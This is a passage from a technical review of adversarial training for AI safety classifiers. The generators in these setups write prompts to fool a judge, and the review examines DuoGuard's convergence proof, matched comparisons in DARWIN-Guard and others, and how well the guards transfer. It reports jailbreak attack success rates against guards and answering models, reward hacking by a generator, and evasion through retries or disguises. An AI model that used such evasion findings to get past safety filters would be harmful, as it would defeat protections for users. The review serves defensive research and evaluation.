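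Here p_θ is the judge, p_φ is the generator and p_ref is the generator's frozen reference copy. The expression is minimised over the judge's probabilities and maximised over the generator's. The first term is the judge's average loss on the generated prompts, and the second penalises the generator for moving away from its reference copy. The second term doesn't depend on the judge, so the judge minimises only its average loss.

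A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. According to the theorem, this game has one, and for a suitable β the alternating updates converge to it linearly, meaning that the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. For example, if every two updates halve the distance, twenty reduce it to about a thousandth.

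### The generator's best response

The proof depends on how each model would respond to the other if it could optimise perfectly. For a given seed, the generator has to spread a total probability of 1 over the prompts it could write. At the optimum, it can't gain by moving a little probability from one prompt to another, so the derivative of its objective must be the same for every prompt:

−log p_θ(y | x̃) − β log [p_φ(x̃) / p_ref(x̃)] − β = constant

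Solving for p_φ gives

p_φ(x̃) ∝ p_ref(x̃) × p_θ(y | x̃)^(−1/β)

The generator multiplies each of its reference probabilities by a factor that grows as the judge gives the correct label a lower probability. This is the earlier formula for a fully trained DPO generator, with the judge's loss as the reward.

Suppose the generator can write only two prompts, with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The judge gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the first prompt and 0.20 on the second, so the second exposes a weakness. At β = 1, the first prompt's weight is 0.9 / 0.99, or 0.909, and the second's is 0.1 / 0.20, or 0.5, which gives the second a share of 0.5 / 1.409, or 35.5%. At β = 0.5, the judge's probabilities are squared before the division, and the second prompt's share rises to 73.1%.

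| β | Weight of first prompt | Weight of second prompt | Second prompt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.117 | 11.5% |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 2.500 | 73.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.459 | about 8 × 10⁶⁸ | practically 100% |

A large β keeps the generator close to its reference, while a tiny β makes it write almost only the prompts the judge handles worst.

The judge's best response is to give each label the probability that the prompt came from a seed with that label. If a text appears 30 times as a rewrite of harmful seeds and 10 times as a rewrite of harmless ones, the judge should give the harmful label a probability of 75%. The best discriminator in a GAN follows the same rule, with "real" and "generated" as the two labels.

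### Why the updates should converge

Deng and colleagues use a theorem of John von Neumann's to show that an equilibrium exists. The game's objective is concave in the generator's probabilities because the average loss is linear in them and the divergence, which is convex, is subtracted. The objective is convex in the judge's probabilities because −log is convex. Von Neumann proved that in such a game it makes no difference which side commits to its strategy first, and this implies that an equilibrium exists.

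The convergence argument bounds how strongly each model reacts to the other. When the judge's probabilities change, the generator's best response changes by at most a₁ times as much. When the generator changes, the judge's response changes by at most a₂ times as much. If a₁ × a₂ is below 1, any change shrinks as it passes through both models, so repeated updates converge to a single fixed point by Banach's fixed point theorem. This point is the equilibrium, because each model is the best response to the other.

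### How large β has to be

The theorem asks only for an "appropriately chosen" β. The proof in the appendix is more specific, and requires

4 / (δ × β × α × γ^(1 + 1/β)) < 1

- γ is the lowest probability that the judge may give to either label on any prompt.
- α is the lowest overall probability with which any prompt in the set may appear.
- δ is a lower limit on the total weight that turns the generator's weights into probabilities. It is close to 1 when β is large.

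Deng and colleagues note that a large enough β will satisfy the condition, but they don't calculate how large. In the two-prompt example, the judge assigns 99% probability to one label, so γ can be at most 0.01, and with only two prompts, α can be at most 0.5. With these values, the condition requires a β of just over 800. At that β, the second prompt's share is 10.02%, compared with 10% under the reference. The proof therefore guarantees convergence only when the judge has almost no effect on the generator.

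The required β grows at least in proportion to the number of possible prompts, because the probabilities of all prompts add up to 1 and so α can't exceed one divided by that number. With 1,000 possible prompts and the same γ, β would have to be about 400,000. A language model can write vastly more than 1,000 texts.

DuoGuard's training used a β of 0.01, about 80,000 times too small to meet the theorem's condition even in the example with two prompts. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this training run, and the convergence guarantee in the paper's abstract isn't evidence about the trained model. The run may still have converged, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof also uses generous upper bounds, so a more careful argument might allow a smaller β.

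A large β would also make the equilibrium less useful. It follows from the definition of the equilibrium that, for any other generator q, the judge's average loss is at most

v + β × D_KL(q ‖ p_ref)

where v is the value of the objective at equilibrium. Consider an attacker who always writes one particular prompt, to which the reference generator gives a probability of one in a million. The divergence is then 13.8. With a β of 0.01, the bound on the judge's loss is only 0.14 higher than v, which is a meaningful promise. With a β of 800, it is over 11,000 higher, and a judge that is nearly certain of the wrong answer would satisfy it. So β must be small for the equilibrium to protect against unusual attackers, and very large for this proof to show that the models reach it.

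### What the theorem leaves out

Even with a suitable β, the theorem is about probability distributions, not network weights. It treats the judge as a table with a separate entry for every possible prompt. Changing one entry doesn't affect the others, so forgetting can't occur. In a real judge, all prompts share the same weights, the loss isn't convex in those weights, and two passes over the data won't find the best possible response.

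The theorem also assumes that the inherited labels are correct. If the generator turns a harmful seed into a harmless question, the best judge in the theory learns to flag that question, because it only appears with the label "harmful". The two models could therefore converge while the judge still gives wrong answers on prompts whose inherited labels are wrong.

The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that the reference generator never writes. The generator's best response multiplies the reference probability, so a probability of zero stays zero. An attacker who uses such a prompt has an infinite divergence in the bound above, which then places no limit on the judge's loss. Deng and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that the judge at equilibrium does its best to detect all possible harmful inputs. For example, a prompt in a language that the generator never writes in could still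 get through.

The working algorithm also differs from the theoretical game, in which the judge trains on everything the generator writes. DuoGuard's judge trains on the seeds and the prompts it misclassifies, so even a perfectly trained judge would respond to a different mix of prompts.

### Whether the models settle in practice

Without a constraint on the generator, the two models could cycle, with the generator returning to old kinds of prompts that the judge no longer detects. Kiela and colleagues warned of a similar problem with human attackers. The penalty on the generator and the old data in the judge's training set both make this cycling less likely.

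None of the experiments shows that the two models stop changing. The 2023 judge's test scores were still rising slowly in the fifth and last round. Deng and colleagues show results for two iterations after training on the seeds. They describe performance as converging by the second, meaning that the scores in the four languages had moved closer together, not that the generator and judge had reached an equilibrium.

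DARWIN's attackers kept finding new weaknesses in the guard. The attacker with a pool of 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of harmful requests against the guard saved when the pool held 50. Later guards were harder to beat, but *DARWIN* reports that newly evolved attacks repeatedly got through. There is no reason to expect this loop to settle, because the attacker also collects strategies from public sources. Each added strategy changes the game, whereas the DuoGuard theorem assumes a fixed set of prompts.

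How fast the judge can catch up may matter more for a deployed guard. In two months, Sangfor's system encountered 15 new types of threat and handled 14 of them without engineers taking over. Ming and colleagues report that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process.

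## Whether the loop adds anything over ordinary training data

In each round, the judge gets more labelled prompts and more training, and either could raise its scores without an adversary. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this in 2023. Later teams ran partial controls, and the DARWIN team came closest to a proper test.

### The comparison that would answer the question

The cleanest design would train three copies of the same judge, with equal numbers of new examples and equal numbers of weight updates. The copies would differ only in where the new prompts came from:

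- ordinary labelled data, with no generator involved
- a generator that never changes
- a generator that adapts to the current judge

If prompts from the fixed generator produce a better judge than ordinary data does, generated prompts are worth having. The loop is also worth running if the adaptive generator improves the judge further. A team that compares its finished judge only with one trained on the seed data can't tell whether an improvement came from using generated prompts, adapting the generator, or having more data.

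All three copies should also see the same share of harmful prompts, since that share affects how readily a judge flags.

Some designs fall between a fixed and an adaptive generator. The generator can stay fixed while the judge trains only on the prompts it got wrong, so the training data still depend on the judge's current weaknesses. Selecting mistakes takes much less computing power than training the generator, so it matters which of the two produces the gains.

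| | Ordinary data | Fixed generator | Adaptive generator | Equal amounts of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | Seed data | No | Yes | No |
| Ilin and colleagues | Existing datasets | Yes, but outside the loop | Yes | No |
| Deng and colleagues (DuoGuard) | Seed data | Round one, mistakes only | Round two, mistakes only | No |
| Yu and colleagues (CHILLGuard) | Seed data | Round one | Round two | Probably, between the two rounds |
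| *DARWIN* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these studies compares all three kinds of data in equal amounts.

### DARWIN-Guard's matched comparison

The DARWIN team trained its guard in five ways, each with the same number of examples and the same budget for generating attacks. It then measured average recall on nine sets of harmful prompts. The top row below is Qwen3Guard, the existing guard that DARWIN-Guard started from.

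| Training | Average recall | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard as released) | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Fixed dataset, written in advance by the finished attacker | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Fixed attacker with 100 strategies | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Fixed attacker with 200 strategies | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Attacker with a growing pool, but no feedback from the current guard | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Full loop | 95.0% | 5.0% |

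The full loop raised recall by 10.3 points over the starting guard. The fixed dataset alone gave 4.9 of those points, and the fixed attacker with 200 strategies gave 7.8. So at least three quarters of the improvement didn't require an attacker that changes. The remaining 2.5 points still matter, because they mean the guard missed a third fewer harmful prompts.

The fixed dataset and the stronger fixed attacker used the same 200 strategies, but the dataset was complete before training began, while the attacker kept writing new prompts during training. In *DARWIN*, the attacker normally tries disguises until one fools the current guard, and the fixed attackers presumably did too. If so, they were already partly adaptive, and the 2.9-point difference comes from searching for the guard's current mistakes.

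Adding strategies did not help by itself. The growing pool without feedback did slightly worse than the fixed attacker with 200 strategies, probably because it began with only 50 and took many rounds to catch up. A developer who already has a large and varied collection of attack types may therefore gain little from adding more, unless they use the guard's mistakes to decide what to add.

This is the best evidence that an adaptive loop improves a judge, but it has three gaps. The most important is the lack of a control trained on ordinary data, since every variant trained on the attacker's prompts. The untrained Qwen3Guard can't serve as this control because the other guards had 10,000 more training examples. A suitable control would be a copy of Qwen3Guard trained on 10,000 existing labelled prompts, including jailbreaks collected by other people.

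The comparison also covers only recall, which the team's own tests had shown a guard can raise by blocking more harmless prompts. The team reports no pass rates on harmless prompts for the four weaker variants. All five variants probably trained on the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts, so a large difference in over-flagging is unlikely, but the published figures can't rule it out.

Sampling error in the average would be only about half a point if each of the nine sets had 300 prompts, but the experiments used a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The 5.4-point lead over the fixed dataset is fairly convincing, while the 2.5-point lead over the best fixed attacker is less so.

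### Attack types kept out of training

A guard could do well on familiar attacks by memorising them. To test for this, the DARWIN team set aside whole families of attacks, grouped by how they work rather than how they are worded. It applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests that were also new to the guards. Software and human reviewers removed anything too similar to the training data, and the team kept only prompts that still made the original harmful request. It then tested every guard on the same prompts.

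Against the guard saved when the attacker had 50 strategies, 54% of these prompts succeeded. Further training reduced that figure by different amounts:

| Training after that point | Success rate of unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|
| Same 50 strategies throughout | 49% |
| Growing pool, no feedback from the current guard | 38% |
| Full loop | 26% |

More training against the same 50 strategies barely helped. The growing pool lowered the success rate of unfamiliar attacks by another 11 points, and feedback from the guard lowered it by 12 more. Feedback had a similar relative effect here and on the nine test sets, removing about a third of the successful unfamiliar attacks and about two fifths of the misses on the nine sets. It added only 3.3 points of recall on the nine sets because there was less room to improve.

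The 49% figure makes a fixed generator look worse than it has to, because the team did not include the fixed attacker with 200 strategies in this test. That attacker had done much better than the one with 100 in the recall comparison. The gap between 38% and 26% is better evidence for adaptation, because those two attackers differ only in whether they received feedback.

About 26% of the unfamiliar attacks still got through the final guard, even though nobody had adapted those prompts to it. A real attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, an attacker with five attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it would still be well above 26%.

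### Apple's results on ToxicChat

Apple's results are much less encouraging. Ilin and colleagues trained a judge on a cleaned mixture of three existing datasets, then trained it further on 10,000 prompts from their generator. They tried this with a fine-tuned generator, then with the generator after one and two rounds of reinforcement learning. The scores are for ToxicChat, the set of real chatbot messages they most wanted to improve on.

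| Judge | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data only | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| After fine-tuning the generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| After one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After two rounds of reinforcement learning | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator lowered F1 by 11 points and raised AUPR by almost 5. Both can happen at once because F1 depends on a single threshold, while AUPR depends only on how the judge ranks the prompts. Suppose that a test has 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and that a judge flags anything with a score of at least 0.5. These figures are invented:

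| | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, threshold 0.5 | 70 | 35 | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| After, threshold 0.5 | 90 | 130 | 41% | 90% | 56% |
| After, threshold 0.8 | 75 | 25 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Further training raised all the judge's scores, so at the old threshold it flags far too many harmless prompts. But it ranks prompts better than before, and at a threshold of 0.8 it has higher precision and recall than the earlier judge.

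Something like this probably happened to Apple's judge. Ilin and colleagues don't report precision or recall, but another of their test sets, HarmBench, contains only harmful prompts. Precision is always 100% on such a set, so recall can be calculated as F1 / (2 − F1). Fine-tuning raised F1 on HarmBench from 0.839 to 0.874, so recall rose from 72% to 78%. The judge became more likely to flag prompts, which may have produced many false alarms on ToxicChat.

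If this is right, the team could have recovered the lost F1 by choosing a new threshold on validation data, but they don't report doing so. Without that step, a developer who replaced the old judge with the new one would have got a worse filter for messages like those in ToxicChat, even though the new judge ranked them better.

Ilin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning the generator brought the greatest improvement and that the gains tend to converge after one iteration. The first claim is true of AUPR but not of F1, which was highest in this series for the judge trained only on existing data. In the later rounds, AUPR fell by 0.7 points and then by 8.1 rather than levelling off.

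They also say that their approaches surpassed earlier results on ToxicChat. The earlier guard they compare against had an F1 of 0.669 and an AUPR of 0.755. The judge trained on existing data alone beats it only on F1, and the judge trained with the fine-tuned generator beats it only on AUPR.

The two reinforcement-learning rounds are a poor test of adaptive generators in general, because reward hacking mislabeled some of the prompts. The fine-tuned generator is a fairer test. But the judge that used it also had 10,000 more examples and more training than the judge without it. No copy of the judge was trained on 10,000 prompts from the generator as it was before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the improvement in AUPR came from targeting the judge's weaknesses or just from extra data.

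Apple's best ToxicChat scores came from a judge trained outside the loop, on generated prompts that the team had filtered for similarity to ToxicChat's validation set. This judge beat the earlier guard on both measures. The models that wrote its training prompts never adapted to it, but the filter makes the comparison with the loop uneven.

### DuoGuard's gains by round

Deng and colleagues measured their judge's average F1 in English, French, Spanish and German after training on the seed data and after each of two rounds. In round one, F1 rose substantially in French and even more in Spanish and German. After round two, the Spanish and German scores had caught up with the French score, and all three were closer to the English score.

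In each round of the algorithm, the generator writes its prompts first and trains afterwards. The prompts for round one therefore came from an untrained generator, so training the generator can't explain the large gains in that round. Those gains could have come from selecting the judge's mistakes, or simply from having more data.

More data in the right languages is a very plausible explanation. The seeds were mostly English, but 87% of the prompts added in round one were in other languages. Real examples could have a similar effect without a generator, as the French seeds had already shown.

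A simple control would be to translate randomly chosen English seeds into the other languages, add as many translations to the training data as the generator had contributed prompts, and retrain the judge. Translation should cause less label drift than asking a model for a new prompt inspired by the old one. It might also do well on the paper's tests, because Deng and colleagues translated four of the six from English. If the judge performed better with DuoGuard's prompts than with the translations, that would justify the extra effort of finding its mistakes.

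The seeds also complicate comparisons with other guards. In English, DuoGuard's average F1 is 74.9%, against 63.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. DuoGuard probably had most of this 11.5-point lead after training on the seeds alone, because only 13% of the prompts added in the first round were in English and the improvements were mostly in other languages. On ToxicChat and BeaverTails, whose training sets are among the seeds, the lead is about 16 points.

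The lead is similar in German, 71.9% to 61.3%, but the loop probably accounts for more of it there, because a judge trained only on the seeds did markedly worse in German than in English. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the competition between the two models from that of the generated data as a whole.

### CHILLGuard's gains by round

Yu and colleagues' results come closer to separating the effect of a trained generator from the effect of generated data. They first trained each judge on about 405,000 seed prompts. In round one, an untrained generator wrote four rewrites of each seed, and they trained a new judge on the seeds and rewrites. In round two, they trained the generator on the judge's mistakes and had it write new rewrites to replace the old ones.

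The scores are F1 on the team's own test set. The last two columns show alternative versions of round two that use different losses to train the generator.

| Judge | Seed data only | Untrained generator | Trained generator, standard DPO | Trained generator, adjusted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 63.8% | 77.4% | 72.6% | 82.7% |
| 4 billion | 79.9% | 85.5% | 88.5% | 89.4% |
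| 8 billion | 78.9% | 84.4% | 88.9% | 89.8% |

The untrained generator accounts for at least half of the total improvement in every row. It added almost 14 points for the smallest judge, but this step also multiplied the training data by up to five. The same number of ordinary prompts might have helped just as much.

Training the generator then added 3 to 5 points in five of six cases. Both rounds should have used about the same amount of data, since the generator wrote four rewrites per seed each time, although the team may have discarded more in one round. The test set has nearly 52,000 prompts, so sampling error is too small to explain differences of this size.

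The exception is the smallest judge with standard DPO, which lost 5 points and ended up worse than with the untrained generator. Its largest loss, 14 points, was on prompts that violate the safety requirements of particular services. Yu and colleagues take the lower scores with standard DPO as evidence that their adjusted loss is necessary. For the two larger judges, though, standard DPO provided most of the benefit of training the generator. A simpler reading is that an adaptive generator usually helps but can do harm.

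The test set also resembles the training data. The team built both with the same pipeline, which made more than 60% of its own prompts by rewriting real ones to disguise their intent. If the test set is a typical sample, most of its prompts are such rewrites. The generator in the loop also produces rewrites, so the judge could have improved partly by becoming familiar with that style. Yu and colleagues test the finished judges on other datasets, but they report the improvement by round only on their own.

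### Progress against a stalled generator

Many teams also track the fooling rate, or a reward based on it, during training. A decline in either is weak evidence of progress because the prompts change along with the judge. If the generator finds one successful trick and keeps using it, the judge can lower the fooling rate by learning only that trick.

Suppose all the generator's prompts are harmful, 90% use one disguise and 10% use another, and the judge misses half of each kind, so the fooling rate is 50%. After further training, the judge catches every prompt with the common disguise but is no better at catching those with the rarer one. The fooling rate falls to 5%, but an attacker who uses the rarer disguise still succeeds half the time.

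The fooling rate can also understate the judge's progress. It stays level if the judge gets much better but the generator improves just as fast.

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the first problem in a system for reviewing code. An attacker hides a security weakness in a change to a program, and a defender has to find it. When the team trained one attacker against one defender, the pair settled on one strategy and both stopped learning. The defender's training reward kept rising even when the attacker was no longer improving, so the team could not use the reward to measure progress.

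They responded by training four attackers and four defenders together, replacing the weakest every 50 rounds with altered copies or combinations of the stronger ones. They measured progress against an outside attacker and saved versions of earlier opponents. Since a saved opponent never changes, a fall in its success rate must be due to the defender. The DARWIN team similarly ran every saved attacker against every saved guard.

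Even a real improvement may be mostly limited to the setting used for training. On the application used for training, the code reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on vulnerable and on clean changes) was 15.8 points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.8, a large general-purpose model. On four applications it had not seen, the lead was only 4.4 points. Its balanced accuracy there was 64.8%, compared with 50% for guessing, and was still 5.5 points higher than that of a reviewer trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

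An attacker from outside the training loop can reveal far larger gaps. DARWIN attacked released models from MAGIC and a similar system called Lifelong Safety Alignment, both of which had trained an answering model against their own attacker. With up to 60 attempts per request, DARWIN's attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of harmful requests. These were answering models, not judges, but a judge trained against only one generator could have the same weakness.

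### Separate scorers for training and reporting

The labels can mislead in a similar way. Many loops use a scorer, either a language model or a classifier, to decide which prompts are harmful or which attacks succeeded. If the same scorer supplies both the training signal and the reported results, the detector can learn the scorer's errors, and the results can count those errors as correct.

Suppose that a scorer labels only 80 of 100 harmful prompts as harmful, because it misclassifies requests disguised as fiction. A judge trained to match the scorer perfectly will flag the same 80 prompts and miss the other 20. Its recall will be 100% when measured against the scorer's labels, but only 80% against correct labels. More rounds of training wouldn't reveal the problem, since every round would reward the judge for the same errors.

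When Pahwa and colleagues applied their method to harmful prompts, they used a classifier from HarmBench for the training signal and a different judge to count the successful attacks afterwards. By that judge's count, the attack success rate fell from 36.0% to 4.6%, compared with 8.9% for WildGuard. The trained guard also matched or exceeded WildGuard's F1 on fixed tests, so it probably didn't achieve the lower rate just by flagging everything.

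WildGuard learned from a fixed dataset, so this is the nearest thing to a comparison between an adaptive loop and ordinary data. The two guards are the same size and were trained on equally large datasets. But they aren't the same model trained in two ways, and a system with eight competing models takes much more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning. The controlled experiment is still needed, and this result is a good reason to run it.

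In the code experiments, Pahwa and colleagues ran each altered program and checked whether an attack on it worked, so they did not need a model to assess the program. Prompts can't be tested this way, because whether a request is harmful is partly a matter of judgement.

Yu and colleagues labelled both CHILLGuard's training set and its test set by having four language models vote on each prompt, with a fifth to break ties. The gains by round therefore measure increases in the judge's agreement with that panel. If the panel consistently mislabels a type of prompt, a judge that learned to make the same mistake would score higher for it.

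The main results for DARWIN-Guard are safer in this respect because the recall figures use labels from nine existing test sets. The model Gemma 4 checked that disguised training prompts still matched their labels. For tests in which an attacker wrote new prompts, GPT-4o judged whether each one was still harmful. The team also had Gemini 3.1 Pro rescore its main attack results on other companies' models and guards, and no success rate changed by more than two points. Two language models can make the same mistakes, so having people label a sample of the prompts would be a stronger check.

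## Whether the judge's gains carry over to other toxicity tasks

A judge that has learned to recognise harmful prompts might also help with related tasks, such as moderating comments. A developer could run it on the new task unchanged or train it further on that task first. They could also use it to detect harmful prompts where people define harm differently. Success in one of these cases doesn't guarantee success in the others, so each needs its own test.

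### The 2023 judge on Wikipedia comments

O'Neill and colleagues used comments from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a public competition based on Wikipedia discussion pages. They first ran their judge, unchanged, on the comments, asking only whether each one was toxic. They then fine-tuned it for 5 epochs on 5,000 of the training comments. For comparison, they fine-tuned an ordinary ada model, with no training on harmful prompts, on the same 5,000 comments.

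| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, unchanged | 59% | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Judge after 5,000 comments | 88% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary ada after 5,000 comments | 82% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

How good 59% accuracy is depends on the share of test comments that were toxic, s. The paper doesn't give s, but it follows from the other figures. With a recall of 0.76, the unchanged judge correctly flagged 0.76s of all comments and missed 0.24s. With a precision of 0.57, it also wrongly flagged 0.76s × 0.43 / 0.57, or 0.57s. Its mistakes add up to 0.81s, which must equal 41% of all comments, so s is about 0.50.

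The judge's accuracy was only 9 points above the 50% expected from guessing on a test that is half toxic. It caught 76% of the toxic comments but also flagged about 58% of the harmless ones. Its F1 was 0.65, slightly below the 0.67 a model would get by flagging every comment. O'Neill and colleagues don't report how ada did on the comments before any training, so even the 9 points may not come from what the judge learned about harmful prompts.

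The judge would be even less useful on a real discussion page. If one comment in ten were toxic, as in the full Wikipedia data, and the judge made errors at the same rates, only about 13% of the comments it flagged would be toxic.

This is not very surprising, because the judge had trained only on prompts, and most comments on a discussion page don't ask for anything.

### The judge as a starting point

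The result was better with further training. After both models trained on the same 5,000 comments, the judge was 6 points more accurate than ordinary ada. Nearly all of the difference was in the toxic comments, where the judge missed 6% and ordinary ada missed 16%. Both models wrongly flagged about a fifth of the harmless comments.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that training on harmful prompts gave the judge general knowledge about inappropriate content. They also suggest that their method could help with translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis, but they tested none of these.

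The judge had other advantages over ordinary ada. Counting repeats, it had already trained on about 9,000 examples before it saw a comment, and the comments added 25,000 more, so it had over a third more training than ada in total. Some of the extra training may have taught it only how to answer with a 0 or a 1, and nothing about harm. Ordinary ada had to learn that answer format from the comments.

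Ada's training was also unstable in the first fine-tuning run. The judge's first run was on the seed prompts, but ordinary ada's was on the comments, so this instability may be part of why ordinary ada scored only 82%.

Four further models would help to separate these explanations. Each would go through a different first stage and then train on the same 5,000 comments:

| First stage of training | What follows if the model also reaches 88% |
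|---|---|
| The 150 seed prompts only | The adversarial rounds added nothing |
| The seed prompts and 250 ordinary labelled prompts | The extra prompts didn't need to be adversarial |
| 400 other Wikipedia comments | Other labelled data on toxicity works as well as prompts |
| 400 examples from an unrelated yes-or-no task | Extra training was enough |

The 400 examples in the last two rows should repeat as often as the judge's training prompts did, so that every model gets the same amount of training. The seed-only model would have been the easiest control to add, because the team had already trained it before round one.

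It is also unclear how much of the 6-point gap is due to chance. The paper reports neither the number of test comments nor any repeated runs. Two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in four on 100 comments, but almost never on 1,000. Even a very large test can't show how much the scores would change if the team retrained both models, and that variation is more of a worry because the first run was unstable.

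Even if the gain is real, its value depends on how many labelled comments a developer has, because earlier training usually helps less as the training data for the new task grows. O'Neill and colleagues tested only one amount of data. If a few thousand more labelled comments had the same effect, it would make little sense to run the loop just to improve a comment classifier. But a developer who already has the judge would get the gain without running the loop again.

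### From comments to prompts

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from comments to prompts, more carefully. The researchers collected 10,166 messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in March and April 2023. About 7% were toxic. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, separately on each of six older toxicity datasets, on all six combined, and on half of their own messages. They trained each version five times with different random seeds and tested it on the other half of the messages. The table gives average scores for some of the versions.

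| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| ConvAbuse (abusive messages to conversational systems) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6% | 32.3% |
| All six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7% | 5.1% |
| ToxicChat messages | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 83.5% |

The model trained on Jigsaw comments missed four out of five toxic messages and nearly all the jailbreaks. Its F1 was 44 points below that of the model trained on ToxicChat, and the standard deviation between runs was only about 4 points, so chance can't explain the gap. The amount of data can't explain it either, because the ToxicChat training set wasn't especially large.

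Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the way people write to chatbots. People post their views directly on social media, but they ask chatbots questions and give them instructions, which can seem friendly even when the aim is toxic. The other scores fit this explanation. ConvAbuse, which also contains messages to machines, was the most useful of the older datasets. Combining all six gave a lower score than ConvAbuse alone, so a greater variety of toxic text didn't make up for how little most of it resembled messages to chatbots.

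Existing moderation tools also did badly. Perspective API, a widely used comment scorer, caught only 2.7% of the toxic messages at its recommended threshold of 0.7. Its scores were useful for ruling messages out, though. To save work, Lin and colleagues had used it to set aside messages that scored below about 0.04, and in a trial this lost only 1 of 48 toxic ones. That threshold still left almost 40% of the messages for people to read, and no threshold separated toxic from harmless messages well.

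Someone who moves a judge to a new task should therefore at least choose a new threshold. O'Neill and colleagues may have missed this easy improvement. The AUROC of their unchanged judge again appears to come from yes-or-no answers, and a different threshold might have done better than 59%.

The two studies don't conflict. Both found that a model did poorly when applied unchanged to the other kind of text. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether training on comments first would help a model that is then trained on prompts, so their results have no bearing on the 6-point gain.

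### DuoGuard's scores test by test

Moving between two sets of harmful prompts should be easier than moving from prompts to comments, but judges' scores still vary a great deal. DuoGuard's 11.5-point lead over Llama Guard 3 in English is an average of six very different results, which Deng and colleagues report test by test:

| Test set | Its training set among DuoGuard's seeds? | DuoGuard (0.5 billion) | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | Difference |
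|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Yes | 70.1% | 54.0% | +16.1 |
| BeaverTails | Yes | 86.1% | 70.1% | +16.0 |
| RTP-LX | No | 91.7% | 48.5% | +43.2 |
| XSafety | No | 48.5% | 40.5% | +8.0 |
| XSTest | No | 82.3% | 88.4% | −6.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 70.8% | 79.0% | −8.2 |

Deng and colleagues removed any overlap between the seeds and the test prompts, so DuoGuard couldn't have memorised the answers. But it still learned from the ToxicChat and BeaverTails training examples what the annotators of those sets count as harmful.

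With BeaverTails, DuoGuard may also have learned Deng and colleagues' rule that a single unsafe label makes a question harmful. If they labelled the test set the same way, DuoGuard, unlike Llama Guard, had been trained on that rule.

DuoGuard's 43-point lead on RTP-LX has no such direct explanation, because the seeds included no RTP-LX data. But RTP-LX is a multilingual test of toxic language, and the seeds contain a lot of toxic language, including the Jigsaw comments and several collections of hate speech, so DuoGuard had trained on similar material from other sources. On the other three test sets without training data among the seeds, Llama Guard averages 69.3% and DuoGuard 67.2%.

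DuoGuard's loss on XSTest is particularly disappointing because XSTest measures whether a model mistakes harmless prompts for harmful ones, and Deng and colleagues had added seed data to prevent that mistake. The data included medical and legal questions and a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to flag.

A judge that scores high on one set may not be good in general. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 was the best of the five guards on XSafety, at 62.3%, but came last on XSTest, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat.

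These figures are for the finished judge, so they don't show how much of any lead comes from the loop.

### Apple's judge on sets it hadn't trained on

Ilin and colleagues do report scores from before and after their judge trained on the fine-tuned generator's prompts. Its F1 on ToxicChat fell, but it rose on the other three sets:

| Test set | Its training set in the data mixture? | F1 before | F1 after | Best earlier result |
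|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Yes | 0.818 | 0.848 | 0.758 |
| HarmBench | No | 0.839 | 0.874 | 0.861 |
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 0.595 | 0.615 | 0.814 |

HarmBench and OpenAI Moderation are the better tests of transfer, because the judge had no training data from either. The improvement on HarmBench is hard to interpret, though, because all its prompts are harmful and flagging more of them always raises the score.

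The comparison with the earlier result on HarmBench is probably invalid too. AUPR is always 1 on a test with only harmful prompts. Apple's judge has an AUPR of 1, but Ilin and colleagues list 0.90 for the earlier guard, so that figure must come from a version of the test with some harmless examples.

On OpenAI Moderation, the loop helped a little. F1 rose by 2 points and AUPR rose from 0.704 to 0.751, so the judge also got better at ranking these unfamiliar prompts. But the best earlier guard had an AUPR of 0.887 and an F1 20 points higher than the judge's. Another Apple judge, trained on 500,000 generated prompts outside the loop, reached an F1 of 0.661.

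### DARWIN-Guard against its starting model

DARWIN-Guard started out as Qwen3Guard, which makes it possible to see what further training changed. *DARWIN* gives the recall of both guards on nine sets of harmful prompts:

| Test set | Qwen3Guard | DARWIN-Guard | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval | 52.0% | 90.0% | 38.0 |
| JailbreakHub | 80.4% | 95.2% | 14.8 |
| SemanticRouter | 74.8% | 87.6% | 12.8 |
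| OpenAI Moderation | 91.6% | 99.4% | 7.8 |
| Aegis2.0 | 84.2% | 91.9% | 7.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.8% | 91.8% | 7.0 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 98.0% | 100.0% | 2.0 |
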